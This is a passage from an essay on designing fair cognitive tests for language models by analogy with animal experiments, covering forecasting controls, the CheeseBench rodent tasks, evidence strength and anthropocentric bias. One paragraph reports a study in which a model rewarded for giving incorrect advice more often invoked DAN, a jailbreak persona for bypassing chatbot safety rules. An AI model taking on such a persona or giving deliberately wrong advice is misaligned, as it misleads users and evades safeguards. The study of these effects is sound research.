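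Comparing a model's answers with a forecasting model's predictions suits some tests better than others. It works for an anxiety questionnaire, which has typical answers but no right ones. If a test has right answers, a capable forecasting model will predict them, so the comparison cannot show whether the tested model memorised them or worked them out. Researchers then need new material, such as the invented people and codebooks in earlier experiments. Another option is to change the model's internal state directly. When researchers swapped "France" for "China" inside a model, the prompt stayed the same, so it could not explain why the answer changed.

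Defenders of the analogy with animals object when critics use the training text to explain away every success. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that this explanation counts against reasoning only if it competes with the explanation that the model reasoned. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic task, and a model may have learned to reason because this helped it predict such sentences. They accept that the two kinds of explanation plausibly do compete for reports of conscious experience, since training text about experiences may be enough to explain how a model produces such reports.

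Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, asks sceptics to state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and to apply the same standard to people. Someone who objects to every success on the grounds that the test was in the training text can never be proved wrong, though the objection may be correct for a particular test. People also learn from what they read. The forecasting control partly meets Gilestro's demand, because it specifies which results would not be open to this objection before anyone has seen them. A similar caution already applies to experiments on people, since participants who guess the expected result can produce it.

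### Rodent tasks with reward as the only feedback

Researchers can also leave out the instructions, so that a model has to discover the task as an animal does. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) converted nine standard rodent experiments into text, including a pool with a hidden platform, a box with two levers and a maze with eight arms. The model receives a map made of keyboard characters and can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. The prompt is the same for every task and does not describe the goal, and the only feedback on the model's moves is a numerical reward.

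| Subject | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7 |
| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model with public weights | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 |
| Random moves | 38.0 |

The comparison with rodents is rough. Bugaud estimated the rodents' success from published learning curves, which describe animals at the end of several training sessions and often measure something other than success, such as path length. The models' averages also use the best of three ways of drawing the map for each task. With the standard overhead map alone, their scores drop by about 5 to 15 percentage points, which could put Claude Opus 4.7 below the rodents.

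Results on single tasks varied greatly. In the eight-arm maze, a model has to collect food from four arms without revisiting any. No model with public weights succeeded on more than 10% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on all of them. In another task, a signal warns of a penalty that the model can avoid by crossing to the other side of a box. A model with public weights reached 95% on this task, while most of the proprietary models reached only 10–40%.

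Even without instructions, a model can use what it read in training. The prompt describes the task as a behavioural experiment, and eight-arm mazes are common in the scientific literature, so a model that recognises one may be able to predict what earns a reward before it has received any. In the pool, the supposedly hidden platform even appears on the map as a symbol. Researchers could separate recognition from learning by keeping the maps and changing the rules, for example by rewarding the model for returning to an arm it has already visited. A model that relies on what it has read should then do badly at first and improve only if it learns from the rewards.

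### Substitutes for hunger

The late-fed rats had no food to run for, so their wandering was not evidence of ignorance. Experimenters could control which rats were hungry and where the food was, and so predict when the rats would use what they had learned. A language model has no hunger, so experimenters need other support for the claim that it knows something but has no reason to show it. Gilestro writes that a base model has no goals of its own, while an assistant's post-training and prompt give it behaviour resembling goals. Language models may also lack curiosity or have a different form of it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models choose goals differently from people.

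A prompt can give a model a goal, such as earning as much reward as it can in CheeseBench. But prompts that improve performance often provide more than a goal. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. Players do well if they anticipate the employer. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1's average payoff was 18.5. In another version, GPT-4.1 was prompted to predict the employer's next decision, and that prediction determined its choice. Its average payoff rose to 27.8, about as much as people earned.

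A higher payoff was not enough to show that the new prompt had brought out an ability to anticipate the employer that the ordinary instructions had missed. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. The new prompt gave the models a different way of choosing, whereas food in a maze gives a rat a reason to run but doesn't help it find the route.

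Moving the threshold on the answer margin is also a poor substitute for motive. It changes how researchers interpret the scores but not what the model computes, so it is more like correcting for a mouse's general readiness to lick. Post-training is closer to feeding because it can reward a model for using what it has stored. But it can also teach the model something new or change what it encodes, as it did in some of the comparisons with base models.

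A good control for both prompts and post-training is a copy of the model that never had the earlier experience but receives the same prompt or rewards. If the experienced model does better than the copy, the difference comes from the experience, whatever else the prompt or training added. Researchers can draw this conclusion without knowing whether the model "wanted" anything.

Scoring far below chance is a sign of low motivation in people, but not in language models. Someone who does so on a two-option memory test probably knows the answers and is choosing the wrong ones on purpose, so neuropsychologists use such tests to detect deliberate failure. The reversed margins in the logic study gave no reason to think the model was trying to fail.

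### When hidden knowledge is the expected result

Latent learning was important because it conflicted with the leading theory, that learning depends on reward. No comparable theory predicts that language models store only what they use immediately. Grzankowski and colleagues describe next-token prediction as an ideal general training objective because so many different tasks can take this form. One would expect a model trained this way to store much more than it uses in any one conversation.

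A result supports one theory over another to the extent that the first gave it a higher probability:

strength of evidence = P(result | theory A) / P(result | theory B)

Suppose that Tolman's theory gave the rats' sudden improvement a probability of 0.8 and the reward theory gave it 0.1. The result would then favour Tolman's theory by a factor of 8. If two theories about language models both give the discovery of unused knowledge a probability of 0.9, the factor is 1 and the discovery favours neither of them. (These numbers are invented.)

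Animal research has had the same difficulty. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned to expect that nothing they did would help. But passivity might also be the normal response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress if they find that they have control. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Schulz and Scheuber describe how Amat and colleagues distinguished between them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control. This fits the second theory, because silencing the region should have prevented the rats from learning to suppress their passivity. It does not fit the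 first, because rats that could end the shocks had no reason to learn that their actions were useless.

A test of a language model is informative if it shows whether the model stores information that does not help it predict text. The inductive-bias tests by Vafa and colleagues come close to this, and the models they tested tended to confuse Othello boards when predicting the next move did not require telling them apart. Failures to use stored information can also be informative. We would expect a model to be able to recite a codebook from its training text, but it is much less obvious that the model would then be unable to encode a message with it.

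### One set of weights and many subjects

It is harder to say what the subject of a test is when testing a language model than when testing an animal. A rat tested on Monday and again on Tuesday is one subject, but Gilestro lists five things that people call a language model: a base model, a post-trained assistant, an agent that uses tools, a system in which people and a model work together, and a commercial product built around any of these. A result about one of them may not apply to the others.

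Schulz and Scheuber ask whether a change in a model's behaviour comes from the conversation or from the weights. A change caused by something earlier in the conversation disappears when a new conversation starts, but a change caused by training the weights remains. In the anxiety study the weights stayed the same, so the high scores describe GPT-4 only in those conversations.

One set of weights can also produce many characters. In a study that Schulz and Scheuber cite, researchers rewarded a model for giving incorrect advice. Afterwards, its written reasoning more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona people had used to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. The rewards may have strengthened a character that the model had learned from text, without the model representing anything about its own situation. To test this, researchers can tell a copy of the model without the reward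 training to play the character and see whether it behaves the same way. They can also remove the internal feature linked to the character from the trained model and see whether the behaviour persists.

Persistence between conversations matters less for modest claims about representation than for claims about belief. Researchers can say that a model represents a particular Othello board while it processes a list of moves, without assuming that anything persists afterwards. But a claim about what a model believes usually implies that it would act on the same belief in other conversations.

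Experiments on language models can also be better controlled than any animal experiment, because copies of a model can start out identical, while two rats always differ in some way. In an earlier preprint, Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In all sixteen pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. Schulz has not yet tested copies that are only told about these histories, and a description alone might still produce the same difference.

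Copies also make it easy to overestimate the size of a sample. Sohail and colleagues count 2,099 individual agents alongside 251 people, but the agents are repeated runs of models from four families. If researchers choose m models at random and run each of them n times, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(models) / m + σ²(runs) / (m · n)

The first term comes from differences between models and the second from variation between runs of the same model. Running one model a thousand times makes the second term almost disappear but does not reduce the first. Researchers can therefore use many runs to learn how GPT-4.1 plays a game, but they learn little about language models in general.

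*CogGym* (2026) adds that studies of a few models quickly lose their relevance because developers keep releasing new models. A researcher who gave the eight-arm maze only to models with public weights might have concluded that language models cannot keep track of where they have been.

### Choosing what counts as the response

A rat at a junction responds by going one way or the other, but researchers have to decide how to turn a language model's token probabilities into a response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a base model can fail a test of tracking a story character's false belief because it cannot answer in the required format. The probabilities it gives to different endings of the story may still show that it can track the belief.

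A model's score also depends on how the task is presented. In CheeseBench, the same model's success ranged from 20% to 57% depending on the wording of the prompt, how many earlier steps it could see and how many moves it had to choose at once. It did better with one earlier step than with ten, and worse when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each of these comparisons used only 15 trials per task, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bugaud attributes the scores to the model and the interface together.

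Sohail and colleagues replaced the three options in rock-paper-scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models show biases when they play under the usual names. But arbitrary letters can also cause problems. In the logic study, they reversed the margins. Researchers can guard against this by testing several sets of labels in different orders and reporting all the results.

Animals, like language models, respond in more than one way. For example, monkeys with damage to the visual cortex could touch a light and still classify the trial as having no light. But researchers can obtain many more measures from a language model, with almost no effort, and may be tempted to keep the most favourable. They can prevent this by choosing the measure before collecting the data, as Sion did in the study of rejected paths. CheeseBench takes the best of three maps for each task, which lets chance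 raise the average.

### Failures caused by the test

Researchers can also be too strict with language models, which Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. One form is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else in the test may have caused the failure. In the mirror test, for example, an experimenter puts a red mark on an animal and watches whether the animal tries to remove it when facing a mirror. An animal that does not care about the mark will fail even if it recognises itself.

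Researchers sometimes test people and language models under unequal conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. The examples might have taught the models something new, but the models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

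A test can also allow a model too little computation to find the answer. In experiments by Pfau and colleagues, transformers had to decide whether any three numbers in a set summed to zero. They did no better than a baseline when they had to answer immediately, but could reach perfect accuracy if they first produced a row of dots. The dots carried no information about the numbers, so they apparently helped by giving the models more steps of computation. In other experiments, a small transformer learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with the method on new problems.

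Researchers cannot always tell whether a demand is separate from the ability under test. Martha Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then shuffled the alphabet and asked similar questions about the new order. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they had a programming tool. Mitchell objected that people solve the puzzles without counting. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, because people also have to track how many steps they have taken, even if they find this easy. Researchers could test this by printing each letter's position next to it. If the models then solved the puzzles, counting would have been the obstacle.

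Comparative psychologists have also found that an animal can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early tests of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight and left the reward in a new place. The dogs often failed to find it, and researchers concluded that they could not track an object they could not see. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and other kinds of test now suggest that they do have the ability.

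Voudouris and colleagues compare this to arithmetic in language models. A model may process a common number such as 100 as a single token, so the digits in a sum like 100,100,100 + 999,999 may not line up. Dividing the numbers into tokens from right to left can greatly improve the answers. A species-fair test allows for such differences in how subjects take in a task, and for differences in their experience.

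This kind of explanation could be used to excuse any failure, so it needs to be tested. In the dog and arithmetic examples, researchers removed the suspected obstacle and performance improved. Without such a test, the obstacle is only a possibility. Concluding that the ability is missing also requires evidence. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who infer from failures on certain puzzles that language models cannot reason at all, as if a system either has an ability completely or lacks it. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they cannot understand questions.

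Another form of anthropocentric bias is to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't achieve it the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a general method different from the one people use. It would still be competent at addition if, unlike a look-up table, it also worked on new sums. This standard justifies some doubts about machines. Voudouris and colleagues note that image-recognition systems can match people on ordinary photographs but fail after changes too small for a person to notice, because they often rely on textures and other superficial features.

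Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a reasonable starting point for investigating language models, but that a model's version of an ability need not share every feature of the human one. Measuring models against people may seem natural because models learn from human text and people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language.

Designing a fair test usually takes several rounds of criticism. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only when it was helped. When they made it bounce only after being pushed down, infants preferred the puppet that pushed it. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that small changes to the puppets might have hidden the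 climber's goal. A 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential to science but rare in AI evaluation.
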